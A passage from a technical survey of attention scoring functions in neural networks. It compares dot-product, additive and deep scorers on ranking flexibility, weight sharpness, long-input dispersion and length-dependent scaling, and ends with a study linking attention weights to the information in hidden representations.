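The dot product can rank neighbours differently for each query, unlike GAT, but it beats GAT only on code and molecules and does worse on the product and protein networks. Flexible ranking evidently doesn't guarantee better predictions. In some link-prediction tasks, a network that weights all neighbours equally did better than every version with attention. To keep the number of parameters down, Brody and colleagues also used the same matrix for queries and keys in both the dot-product and the GATv2 runs. This restriction, which a Transformer doesn't have, made the score between nodes $i$ and $j$ the same whichever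 node was the query.

### Keys that a dot product cannot put first

Brody and colleagues proved that dot-product attention is dynamic when the representations are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Without that condition it can fail. Suppose a key lies on the line segment between two others, $k_m = \lambda k_1 + (1-\lambda) k_0$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Then

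$$q^\top k_m = \lambda\, q^\top k_1 + (1-\lambda)\, q^\top k_0,$$

which is an average of the other two scores and cannot exceed both. No query puts the middle key first. An additive scorer with biases has no such difficulty, because $\tanh(k + 1) - \tanh(k - 1)$ is highest at $k = 0$ and falls off on both sides. Brody and colleagues don't expect the limit to do harm in practice, since a node has few neighbours and some nodes may never need to come first.

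Fang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *KAA*, argue that the division into static and dynamic is too coarse. Most scoring functions in use are already dynamic, and GAT stops being static with the addition of an absolute value and a minus sign. The test also considers only the top key. They propose measuring the worst-case distance between the desired ranking and the closest ranking a scoring function can produce. The distance between two rankings is the square root of the summed squared differences in the keys' positions.

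The formulas cover neighbours in one regular arrangement. For 64 neighbours with eight-dimensional inputs, they give a worst-case distance of at least 148 for a linear score and between 121 and 148 for a ReLU network with eight hidden units. Completely reversing a ranking would give a distance of 296. A small network may therefore be hardly better than a linear score, despite the universal approximation theorem's guarantee for large networks. These bounds don't apply directly to the scorers in text classifiers, which often have 128 units or more.

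### Positive and negative words in a pooling classifier

Attention pooling has no query, so each scoring function ranks hidden representations the same way for every text. The functions differ in the kinds of ranking they can learn. Sentiment is a good test because positive and negative words matter about equally to a sentiment classifier, and their representations may point in opposite directions. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, across a range of models, one direction captures most of the sentiment, with positive at one end and negative at the other.

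Let $x$ be a word's position along that direction, with positive words at 3, neutral words at 0 and negative words at −3. A linear score is $e = wx$. If $w$ is positive, positive words score above neutral ones and negative words score below them. A negative $w$ reverses the order. In any number of dimensions, $w^\top(-h) = -w^\top h$, so two opposite representations can't both score above zero. Adding a constant $b$ doesn't change the weights, because it cancels in softmax just as the query term did.

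The classifier may still work. With $w = 1$, the review "a dull dated film" gets weights of 0.48, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.48, and the weighted average of $x$ is about −0.14. A classifier that labels a review negative when this average is below zero gets the right answer, even though its heatmap highlights "a" and "film".

A tanh scorer without bias terms has the same limit, however many units it has. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$,

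$$e(-h) = \sum_i v_i \tanh(-w_i^\top h) = -\sum_i v_i \tanh(w_i^\top h) = -e(h).$$

A function with this property is called odd. A neutral word at zero scores zero, and if a positive word scores above it, the opposite negative word must score below. Biases remove the limit. Two tanh units with biases of −1 and 1 can form the score

$$e = 3\,[\tanh(x - 1) - \tanh(x + 1)],$$

which is −4.57 for a neutral word and −0.11 for a word at 3 or −3. The gap of 4.46 gives either kind of sentiment word about 87 times the weight of a neutral one. A ReLU network can do this even without biases, because $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$.

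| Score | $x = -3$ | $x = 0$ | $x = 3$ | Weight of "dull" in the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $x$ | −3 | 0 | 3 | 0.02 |
| Tanh without biases, $3\tanh(x)$ | −2.99 | 0 | 2.99 | 0.02 |
| Tanh with biases, as above | −0.11 | −4.57 | −0.11 | 0.49 |
| ReLU without biases, $\lvert x\rvert$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.48 |

In this example, which words the additive pooling scorer can rank highest depends on the offset $b$, which some papers leave out. A ReLU scorer without biases is also limited, but less so. Its score changes in proportion to the distance from zero, so it cannot rank a mildly positive word above both a neutral word and a strongly positive one.

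### Can the encoder make up for a simple score?

These limits apply to fixed hidden representations, but training adjusts the encoder along with the scorer. Suppose the encoder adds a second component that measures sentiment strength regardless of sign, so that $h = (x, |x|)$. Positive words are now at $(3, 3)$ and negative words at $(-3, 3)$, so they are no longer opposites. A linear score that uses only the second component ranks both above neutral words. The bias-free tanh scorer needs only a component of $h$ that has the same nonzero value for every word, because the weight on that component acts as a bias.

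A nonlinear encoder can easily compute such components, so a simple score doesn't rule out a readable heatmap. But the encoder may not learn the extra direction, especially if the classifier is accurate without it. The researchers Sun and Lu have analysed the separate question of how training changes the scores of positive and negative words.

An encoder can also make the word labels misleading. In experiments on film reviews, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* found that removing the sentiment direction reduced a language model's above-chance accuracy by 76%. Removing it only at commas caused nearly half of that drop. Commas are neutral, but their hidden representations had collected sentiment from the surrounding text, so a score function that ranked a comma highly might be picking out useful information.

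Some evidence suggests that richer representations can help Transformers without any change to the score. In *Beyond Linearity in Attention Projections*, Karbevski (2026) kept the scaled dot product but replaced the linear map that produces the query with a small nonlinear network of about the same size. In a language model with 124 million parameters, this lowered perplexity by 6.81%. Enlarging other layers instead lowered it by only 2.72%, despite adding 12.5% more parameters outside the embeddings. Karbevski ran each configuration once, and the best run used a peak learning rate six times that of the baseline, so part of the gain may come from tuning. The score is also still linear in the key, so a key between two others cannot rank highest.

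### The rank limit on dot products

A head with queries and keys of dimension $d$ compares two tokens using only $d$ products. In a table of the scores of $n$ queries against $n$ keys, every row is a weighted sum of the same $d$ rows, so the table has rank at most $d$.

With $d = 1$, a head can rank the keys only in ascending or descending order. With $d = 2$, the keys are points in a plane and the query sets a direction. Turning the query through a full circle swaps the order of each pair of keys twice, so ten keys have at most 90 rankings, out of more than 3.6 million possible orderings. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (2023) derives bounds on this number in higher dimensions for recommenders that use the dot product to rank items for a user.

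A better encoder only partly removes this limit. Chlon and Chlon (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity*, point out that the rank is at most $d$ however the network computes its queries and keys. Processing each token separately can add a feature such as the strength of its sentiment, but it cannot compute in advance how two tokens compare. For example, the cosine between two unit vectors in three-dimensional space is a sum of three products, so a head with $d = 2$ can only approximate it, perhaps by leaving out one axis. Earlier layers can get around this limit by moving information between tokens.

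In *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved that a head can produce any table of positive weights if $d$ is at least the number of tokens and the token representations are linearly independent. With a smaller $d$, a head cannot produce some tables. Their counterexample has two tokens with one-dimensional representations, 1 and 0. The second token's query is always zero, so both tokens score zero against it and get equal weights.

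They also trained versions of BERT, a Transformer for language understanding, with the same total size but different numbers of heads. Going from 8 heads of dimension 128 to 32 heads of dimension 32 lowered the F1 score on a question-answering test from 90.89 to 90.45. This drop fits the theory, but it is small for a fourfold cut in head dimension.

Larger losses appear in tasks that require comparing vectors along many dimensions at once. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, studied the task of finding which of several points on a sphere is nearest to a query point. On a sphere of radius 1, the squared distance between $x$ and $y$ is $2 - 2\,x^\top y$, so the nearest point is the one with the largest dot product. One head of full dimension can solve the task to any accuracy. With heads of a smaller dimension $r$, the number of heads a single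 layer needs for high accuracy grows exponentially with the number of missing dimensions, even when there are only two points to choose from. The proof covers any scoring function that receives the keys through an $r$-dimensional projection, including a feed-forward network. Replacing the dot product with an additive score therefore doesn't help if the projection has already removed the relevant information from the keys.

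*Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (Kuang, Amsel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar threshold in six-layer Transformers. The models received examples of an unknown linear rule and had to apply it to a new input. They failed unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the input dimension.

A reader of a heatmap usually cares about the first few tokens, and for these the limit is much less severe. Three dimensions are enough to put any one of any number of keys first. Give key number $t$ the vector $(1, t, t^2)$. The query $(-s^2, 2s, -1)$ then scores it at

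$$-s^2 + 2st - t^2 = -(t - s)^2,$$

which is highest for $t = s$. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) gives the general result: $2m + 1$ dimensions are necessary and sufficient to separate any $m$ items from all the rest, however many there are. The vectors in this construction have very uneven sizes, but *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites a related result for approximating whole tables of weights. If each query attends to only a few tokens, the necessary dimension grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

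Attending to many tokens at once is harder than attending to one. According to *First Passage Attention* (2026), a head of dimension $d$ can realise every split into selected and unselected keys for at most $d + 1$ keys. With $d = 64$ that is 65 keys, far fewer than a long text contains. The head dimensions of present models are therefore more than large enough to choose the top token, but too small to choose the whole ranking freely.

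### Feed-forward scoring in Transformers

If nonlinear scores can produce rankings that dot products cannot, one might put them into a Transformer. DiGiugno and Mahmood (2025), in *Neural Attention*, did so with the score

$$e = w^\top \sigma(W_h\,[q; k] + b_h) + b_a,$$

where $[q; k]$ is the query and key joined into one vector and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. They present this as an advance on additive attention, which they describe as turning the query and the key into separate numbers and adding these. By the cancellation argument, that score would give every query the same weights. But additive attention applies tanh after adding the two vectors, as the formula in *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* shows. Multiplying the joined vector by $W_h$ is the same as computing $W_q q + W_k k$, so Neural Attention is essentially additive attention with biases.

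They also state that every pair of positions has its own learned parameters. With their text length of 1,024 tokens, even a single hidden unit per pair would take more than four million parameters. Their language models grew by only about half a million parameters, so the pairs must share them, as in ordinary additive attention.

A feed-forward score needs a separate vector for every pair of tokens, which takes a lot of memory. DiGiugno and Mahmood therefore used it only in the first of eight layers and kept dot products in the rest. In some runs they also projected the queries and keys from 64 dimensions down to 16 or 2 before scoring. They trained the models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with these results:

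| First-layer score | Perplexity | Memory per text (GB) | Time per text (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, 64 dimensions | 26.03 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Feed-forward, 2 dimensions | 24.71 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Feed-forward, 16 dimensions | 24.55 | 4.9 | 15.8 |
| Feed-forward, 64 dimensions | 24.77 | 8.7 | 48.1 |

The best version lowered perplexity by 5.7%. The two-dimensional version did nearly as well, using 40% more memory and 37% more time than the dot product. This suggests that the first layer of a small language model, unlike the nearest-neighbour task, doesn't depend on comparing tokens along many dimensions. In image classification, the two-dimensional version raised accuracy from 83.7% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and from 55.6% to 59.9% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

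DiGiugno and Mahmood report one figure per configuration, but not how much results vary between runs. Their gain is also about the same size as the one Karbevski obtained with an ordinary dot product and nonlinear queries, though on different data. *Invertible Query-Key Coupling Composes with Attention Mechanisms* (2026) lists other attempts to make the query-key interaction nonlinear, some by changing the vectors and others by changing the score.

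In *Neural Attention*, DiGiugno and Mahmood measured perplexity, accuracy, memory and speed. They did not analyze the attention weights, so they did not compare which tokens each score ranked highest or how sharp the weights were. The lower perplexity could come from better rankings in the first layer, from sharper or flatter weights, or from the extra 1% of parameters.

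## How do training and input length change the spread of the weights?

Two classifiers with the same scoring function can produce very different weights. Training determines how large the scores become, and input length determines how much weight a given lead in score produces.

### A learned query can undo the scaling

In a pooling classifier, dividing the score $w^\top h_j$ by $\sqrt{d}$ doesn't limit how sharp the weights can become, because training can lengthen the vector $w$ by the same factor.

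The division by $\sqrt{d}$ affects the starting weights and the speed of training. Let $u = w/\sqrt{d}$ be the vector that effectively multiplies $h_j$, and let $d = 128$, so that $\sqrt{d}$ is about 11.3. If $w$ starts at the same size with or without the division, the division makes the initial scores 11.3 times smaller and the initial weights flatter. The gradient for $w$ is also 11.3 times smaller than the gradient for $u$, and each step in $w$ moves $u$ by only $1/11.3$ of that step. Under plain gradient descent, $u$ therefore changes 128 times more slowly than it would without the division. With Adam, a common optimiser that roughly cancels out the size of the gradient, it changes about 11 times more slowly. If training stops early or penalises large parameters, the division may well leave the weights flatter.

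The matrices $W^Q$ and $W^K$ in a Transformer can compensate for a fixed temperature in the same way. *MultiMax* (Zhou, Fritz and Keuper, 2024) reports results for a small image Transformer trained at several softmax temperatures. Its accuracy on the labelled photographs of ImageNet stayed between 79.5% and 80.0% at temperatures from 0.5 to 10. At a temperature of 0.1 it fell to 5.1%, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to a poor learning signal.

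### Why very sharp weights learn slowly

The gradient of softmax shows where that signal goes. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the context vector $c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Besides raising $\alpha_j$ at the rate of $\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)$ given earlier, a small increase in the score $e_j$ lowers every other weight $\alpha_t$ at a rate of $\alpha_t\alpha_j$. Adding up the effects on $c$ gives

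$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_j} = \alpha_j\; g^\top (h_j - c).$$

If one token has nearly all the weight, this is close to zero for every token. The other tokens have an $\alpha_j$ near zero. The top token has an $\alpha_j$ near one, but $c$ is then almost the same as that token's representation $h_j$, so $h_j - c$ is close to zero.

In the film review with scores of 0, 2, 1 and 0, "film" has a weight of 0.08. Multiplying all the scores by five lowers this weight to 0.00005. If "film" mattered for the label, training would raise its score more than a thousand times more slowly after that change.

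Learning slows down without stopping completely. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, worked out the rate for a softmax that has to learn nearly one-hot weights. Let $\beta$ be the standard deviation of its scores. Once $\beta$ is large, the remaining errors come mainly from inputs whose two highest scores almost tie, and the share of such inputs falls as $1/\beta$. The loss therefore falls as $1/\beta$ and its slope as $1/\beta^2$. With $\tau$ for training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, this gives

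$$\frac{d\beta}{d\tau} \propto \frac{1}{\beta^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta \propto \tau^{1/3}.$$

Doubling the size of the scores thus takes eight times as much training. In the Pythia language models, the scores of some attention heads grew at close to this rate late in training, but the scores in the final softmax, which predicts the next token, did not.

### Scores and embeddings that grow together

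Training also changes the vectors that attention averages. *On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models* (Lu, Mao and Nayak, 2021) studies this with a simple topic classifier. Each sentence contains one topic word, which determines the label, and $m$ other words chosen at random. Every word has an embedding, which goes into the weighted average, and a separate key. A word's score $s$ is the inner product of its key with a fixed query. All scores start near zero, so the model at first weights all words almost equally.

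A topic word's embedding moves at a speed proportional to its attention weight. As it moves in the direction that helps the classifier, it stands out more from the other words, and by the gradient formula above its score rises. This increases its weight, and the embedding moves faster still. Lu and colleagues derived an exact relationship between the score and the length of the embedding $v$ (multiplied by the norm of the query):

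$$\|v\| = \sqrt{2\left(s + \frac{e^{s} - 1}{m}\right)}$$

When 20 other words each have a score of zero, a topic word with a score of 1 has a norm of 1.47 and gets 12% of the weight. With a score of 3, it has a norm of 2.81 and gets 50%. This relationship between score and norm holds for any classifier after the attention layer. Lu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed linear classifier, the score keeps growing as the loss approaches zero, so minimizing the loss alone keeps sharpening the weights.

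Lu and colleagues' synthetic dataset had four topics with two topic words each. All three kinds of classifier reached 100% test accuracy, and the measured scores and norms closely followed the formula. When they froze either the scores or the embeddings, the loss fell more slowly than when both could change. Early in training, though, a topic word's score can fall if its embedding starts out pointing in an unhelpful direction, and the lower score slows changes to the embedding. The positive relationship between score and norm held when the query was trainable, and the fit to the formula improved as the query's initial norm increased.

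Simpler classifiers produced larger attention scores. A more flexible classifier can fit more of the data by itself, so less of the gradient reaches the attention layer. Two studies of the same scoring function could therefore report differently sharp weights just because their classifiers differ.

On film reviews, the highest-scoring words changed during training. "Best" appears in 128 training examples, of which 103 are positive, and "powerful" appears in 36, all positive. "Best" gained weight faster at first because it is more common, but its score later dropped while the score of "powerful" kept rising. Across the whole training set, the top-weighted words were at first mostly common words with mixed labels, and later rarer words more strongly associated with one label. When training stops therefore affects which words rank highest as well as how sharp the weights are. These experiments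 all used dot-product scores, so they don't show whether additive or deep scorers go through the same stages.

### Entropy collapse and query-key normalisation

In large Transformers, growing scores can disrupt training. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, tracked the entropy of the attention weights in models for images, speech and text. Very low entropy, which they call entropy collapse, tended to occur with an oscillating or diverging loss. When they doubled the learning rate of one image model, the entropy of all its attention layers fell to nearly zero and training diverged.

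One experiment tested whether sharp weights cause the instability by cutting the softmax temperature to a tenth partway through training. Cutting it at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, made training unstable. After a cut at epoch 50, the model recovered but ended with lower accuracy than a model whose temperature was unchanged.

They also proved a lower limit on the entropy that depends on $\sigma$, a measure of how much the query and key matrices can stretch the input. For large $\sigma$ and $n$ tokens, the limit behaves like $n\sigma e^{-\sigma}$, so it falls almost exponentially as $\sigma$ grows. With 100 tokens, the full formula gives a minimum effective number of tokens of about 12 at $\sigma = 5$ and 1.05 at $\sigma = 10$.

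Zhai and colleagues associate entropy collapse with large gradients, which seems to contradict the vanishing gradient derived above. The two may both be right, because softmax passes on almost no gradient when one score is much larger than the rest, but when two large scores are close, a tiny change in the parameters can move nearly all the weight from one token to the other.

The form of the dot product makes this growth more likely. *QUEST* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which large key norms cause the related query norms to increase, much like the loop between scores and embeddings in Lu and colleagues' classifier. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) suggests that the scores' quadratic dependence on the parameters may cause it, because doubling both $W^Q$ and $W^K$ quadruples every score. In an additive scorer, larger $W_q$ and $W_k$ only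 push the tanh units towards their limits, and doubling $v$ only doubles the scores.

Zhai and colleagues' remedy divides each weight matrix by the most it can stretch any vector, then multiplies it by a learned number. Seven of eight training configurations for an image model diverged without this change, but all eight converged with it, reaching an average accuracy of 81.4%. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) lists other options, including one that shrinks the weight matrices whenever the scores exceed a threshold.

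The simplest common remedy is QK-Norm. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, it allowed a 1.2-billion-parameter model to be trained at the very high learning rate of 0.3. With QK-Norm, the scores can grow only through the learned gain, which in *IMU-1* (2026) is a single number that starts at 1. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) reports that the largest score in a 400-million-parameter model rose and gradually levelled off.

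The spread also depends on which components the model normalises together. OLMo 3 normalises the queries of all heads in a layer as one long vector, and does the same for the keys. This fixes the size of the whole vector but lets one head's part grow while the others shrink. With 32 heads of dimension 128 and gains of 1, a single head's scores could in principle reach ±362, compared with ±11.3 with each head normalised separately. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with layer-wise normalisation and the Muon optimiser, in which the scores kept growing and a few heads became highly concentrated. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth.

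### Why longer inputs flatten the weights

Every token adds a positive term to the denominator of softmax, so the same lead in score gives a token a smaller weight in a longer text. If one word in a review scores 4 points above all the others, it gets 74% of the weight among 20 words but only 22% among 200.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, by Veličković and colleagues, turns this into a lemma. Suppose all scores lie between fixed limits $m$ and $M$, and the temperature is 1. The numerator of any weight is then at most $e^M$, and the denominator is at least $n e^m$. Swapping the limits gives a lower bound, so

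$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-(M-m)} \;\le\; \alpha_j \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{M-m}.$$

Every weight therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the text grows, including the largest. Veličković and colleagues call this dispersion.

An additive scorer with fixed parameters keeps its scores within a fixed range for any input, because their magnitude never exceeds the sum of the absolute values in $v$. Dot-product and deep scores stay within a fixed range only if their inputs are bounded. In a Transformer, these inputs are bounded because there are finitely many different tokens and the layers are continuous functions that keep bounded inputs bounded. Veličković and colleagues use this to prove that every attention head that attends to the whole text must eventually disperse as the text gets longer.

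This may matter only in very long texts. The second column below shows the highest weight an additive scorer can give when the absolute values in $v$ sum to 5. The last column shows how far a token must score above all the others to get half the weight under any scoring function.

| Tokens | Highest possible weight, sum of 5 | Lead needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.996 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 6.9 |
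| 10,000 | 0.69 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 13.8 |

When the input becomes ten times longer, a token's score needs to lead the others by only 2.3 more points to keep the same weight. An additive scorer could give one token in a million half the total weight if the absolute values in $v$ summed to 6.9. But training on short texts does not push the sum that high.

Veličković and colleagues showed the effect with a single dot-product head. Each item in a set had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes, and the model had to name the class of the item with the highest priority. They trained it on sets of 5 to 16 items and tested it on larger ones. They also tried a remedy, adaptive temperature, which measures the entropy of the weights, uses a fitted formula to choose a temperature of at most 1, and applies softmax again. The average accuracies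 over ten runs were:

| Items | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

At 16,384 items, the ordinary model is barely better than guessing among ten classes, and adaptive temperature helps only a little. It can sharpen the weights but cannot correct their ranking, so it can make the output worse when the wrong item has the highest score.

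Dispersion probably explains only part of the decline. With 16 random priorities between 0 and 1, the two highest differ by about 0.06 on average, but with 16,384 they differ by 0.00006. The larger sets therefore contain many near-ties, which would be hard to separate even if softmax's denominator didn't grow.

Adaptive temperature helped the smaller Gemma model more on thirty algorithmic tasks such as sorting. Applying it only at test time did not work well, partly because a number often spans several tokens and the formula is designed to pick out one. When Veličković and colleagues also used it during fine-tuning, accuracy improved on nearly all the tasks.

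### When one large input takes all the weight

Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, found the opposite failure in small Transformers trained to judge whether every number in a sequence is positive. The training numbers came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The models handled longer sequences when the numbers were of the usual size. But when a sequence contained the number 70, that number got almost all the attention, and the model classified the whole sequence as positive whatever the other numbers were.

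They explain the collapse with a lower bound. If the top score exceeds all the others by at least $\delta$, then

$$\alpha_{\max} \ge \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\delta}}.$$

Naim and colleagues put the point of collapse at a lead of about 4, but the lead needed depends on $n$. A lead of 4 gives the top token 85% of the weight among 11 tokens, 58% among 40 and 22% among 200. The number 70 presumably produced a much larger lead, because their models represent each number by a vector whose length is proportional to the number.

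Both failures follow from the same expression, which depends on the size of $n$ relative to $e^{\delta}$. If the text grows while the scores stay within fixed limits, $n$ becomes much larger than $e^{\delta}$ and the weights flatten. When the length is fixed and one score rises far above the others, $e^{\delta}$ becomes much larger than $n$, so one token gets nearly all the weight. The dispersion theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, which rules out arbitrarily large inputs. Naim and colleagues' models accept any real number, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

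An additive scorer with modest values in $v$ would be less prone to the second failure, since tanh gives nearly the same output for 70 and 700, but the same limit leaves it prone to the first. Naim and colleagues found no consistent improvement from changing the temperature, even when its value was trainable. Replacing the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly for large scores did help.

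### Adjusting the scale to the length

*TabICLv2* (2026) points out that the factor $1/\sqrt{d}$ corrects for the dimension $d$ of the vectors but not for the length $n$ of the text. The lead a score needs over the others to keep the same weight grows with $\log n$, so one remedy is to multiply the scores by $\log n$.

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, arrived at this rule by experiment. Nakanishi trained a language model with 162 million parameters and let it learn a separate multiplier for every length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned values closely followed a logarithm plus a constant. The resulting method, SSMax, multiplies each score by $s\log n$, where each head learns its own $s$:

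$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{(s\log n)\,e_j}}{\sum_k e^{(s\log n)\,e_k}} = \frac{n^{s e_j}}{\sum_k n^{s e_k}}$$

With SSMax, the top weight approaches 1 as the text grows if the top score is more than $1/s$ above the second. It still approaches 0 if all the scores lie within $1/s$ of each other. In Nakanishi's example, one token scores 3, all the others score −2, and $s$ is 0.43. With 10 tokens, softmax and SSMax both give the top token 94% of the weight. With 10,000 tokens, softmax gives it 1.5% and SSMax gives it more than 99.99%.

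Nakanishi tested retrieval by hiding a seven-digit number in a long text and asking models for it. The model with SSMax found the number fairly reliably in texts up to about ten times as long as those in training, while the standard model failed beyond short texts. In texts of 8,000 tokens, none of the standard model's heads gave the number much weight. Adding SSMax to a model after training helped less than training with it from the start.

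The same multiplier would work for an additive scorer. If the absolute values in $v$ sum to $S$, the largest gap between scores becomes $2Ss\log n$. This is enough to keep the weights sharp at any length if $2Ss$ is greater than 1.

*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that too large a multiplier also does harm. In the paper's simplest model, each token has a similarity of 1 to itself and $\rho$ to every other token, and the multiplier is $\gamma\log n$. If $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, the weights become uniform in long texts. If $\gamma$ is above that value, each token attends only to itself, and the layer no longer combines information from different tokens.

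Other analyses give different rules, depending on the assumed distribution of the scores. The last column shows how much each rule increases the multiplier when a text grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens.

| Multiplier grows as | Where the rule comes from | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log n}$ | Theory with normally distributed scores | 1.4 times |
| $\log n$ | SSMax; theory with a fixed gap between scores | 2 times |
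| $(\log n)^2$ | YaRN, a method for extending language models to longer texts | 4 times |
| $n^{2/(d-1)}$ with $d = 65$ | Theory with keys spread over a sphere | 1.2 times |
| $n^{2/(d-1)}$ with $d = 5$ | The same | 32 times |

The sphere results come from Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*. As the number of keys on a sphere grows, more of them fall close to the query and to one another, so a larger multiplier is needed to separate them. This crowding happens quickly when the sphere has few dimensions. Well below the critical multiplier, no key has a noticeable share of the weight. At the critical multiplier, a few of the nearest keys share most of it, and well above that the nearest key gets all of it.

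Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, replace these separate assumptions with a count, $N(t)$, of the tokens that score within $t$ of the top one, including the top token itself. The critical multiplier is the largest value of $\log N(t)/t$ over all $t$. Suppose a text has a million tokens and all but the top one trail by 10 points. The critical multiplier is then $\log(1{,}000{,}000)/10$, or about 1.4. If 100 of them trail by only 1 point, those 100 matter more than all the rest, and the multiplier rises to $\log(101)/1$, or about 4.6.

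Their experiments confirm that $\log n$ isn't always the best choice. For Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than those in its training, the multiplier that gave the lowest perplexity grew as $\log n$ raised to a power between 2 and 2.5. When they repeated Nakanishi's experiment with learned multipliers, the best-fitting power was only 0.4 to 0.5. However, they fitted the curve without the constant that Nakanishi included, so the two fits don't directly contradict each other.

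A multiplier that depends on length seems to help more than a fixed one. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), multiplying all scores by 1.5 improved retrieval from long texts, but a multiplier that grew logarithmically with a token's position improved it further. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025), which also adjusts the scores according to position, reports that its models handled texts at least 16 times longer than those in training.

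A single rule for the whole network may still be too crude. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that heads need separate multipliers because they have different functions, which is consistent with how widely score gaps vary across Gemma's heads. *SharpDraft* (2026) treats the number of keys and the score gap between the top keys and the rest as separate causes of flattening, and scales the queries to keep the top keys' share of the weight roughly constant. Another approach is to reduce $n$. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) blames dispersion for failures to find the right document among a million tokens. It considers scoring whole documents first, then applying softmax only to the tokens of a shortlist.

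## Do the largest weights fall on the most informative representations?

A scoring function can produce sharp weights and flexible rankings and still put its largest weights on tokens that have little to do with the prediction. For all three functions, Wen and colleagues estimated how informative the hidden representations in each trained model are about its output, then checked whether the most informative ones get the largest weights. Additive attention did best, deep attention came close behind and dot-product attention did much worse.

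Wen and colleagues presented the study at a NeurIPS 2022 workshop. There appears to be no published replication and no later study that uses the same measure.

### From attention ranks to a correlation

The comparison relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For two variables that each take finitely many values, it is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

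Suppose a classifier labels half of all film reviews positive, and the top-weighted word is praise in half the reviews and criticism in the rest. If the kind of word always matches the label, it provides 1 bit of information, which removes all uncertainty about the label. If it matches in 80% of the reviews, it provides 0.28 bits, and if it matches in 50%, it provides none.

Hidden representations are vectors of real numbers that hardly ever repeat exactly, so one can't simply count how often each occurs. Wen and colleagues got around this as follows:

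1. They ran a trained model on the test texts and ranked the hidden representations in each text by attention weight.
2. They collected the top-ranked representation from every text into one group, the second-ranked ones into another, and so on.
3. They sorted the representations into 50 to 200 clusters of similar vectors and replaced each vector with the number of its cluster. In two-class tasks, they also sorted the model's raw outputs into five clusters. In the other tasks, they used the predicted class.
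4. For each group, they estimated the mutual information between cluster number and output.
5. They computed the weighted Kendall correlation between these estimates and the groups' average attention weights.

They left out the lowest ranks because short texts have too few tokens to fill them and representations with tiny weights receive very little training.

The ordinary Kendall correlation is the share of pairs of groups that the two rankings order the same way, minus the share they order differently. The weighted version gives more influence to pairs with large attention weights. For example, three groups might have average weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with each pair counting in proportion to the product of its two weights. If the groups contain 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 bits, only the lower two are in the wrong order, and the correlation is 0.78. If they contain 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 bits, only the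 top two are in the wrong order, and the correlation drops to −0.33. The unweighted correlation is 0.33 in both cases.

### Additive attention had the highest correlation

Wen and colleagues combined the three scoring functions with three encoders and trained each combination ten times on each of eleven datasets, which makes 990 models. The average correlations were:

| Encoder | Additive | Deep | Dot product |
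|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.92 | 0.80 | |
| Convolutional network | 0.88 | 0.83 | |
| Multilayer perceptron | about 0.60 | about 0.59 | |
| All encoders | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 |

The two figures for the multilayer perceptron can be calculated from the other averages. The only number the paper gives for the dot product is the overall average, but its plots show lower correlations for the dot product than for the other two functions on every dataset and with every encoder.

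The encoder matters about as much as the scoring function. Replacing the BiLSTM with a multilayer perceptron lowers the correlation for additive attention by about 0.32, nearly as much as the 0.35 gap between additive and dot-product attention. Additive attention has a clearly higher correlation than deep attention only with the BiLSTM, and the two are comparable on most of the classification datasets.

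Correlations were lower in question answering and in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The drop was largest with the multilayer perceptron. In question answering, models with convolutional or multilayer-perceptron encoders were also much less accurate than those with a BiLSTM.

### What "preserving information" means

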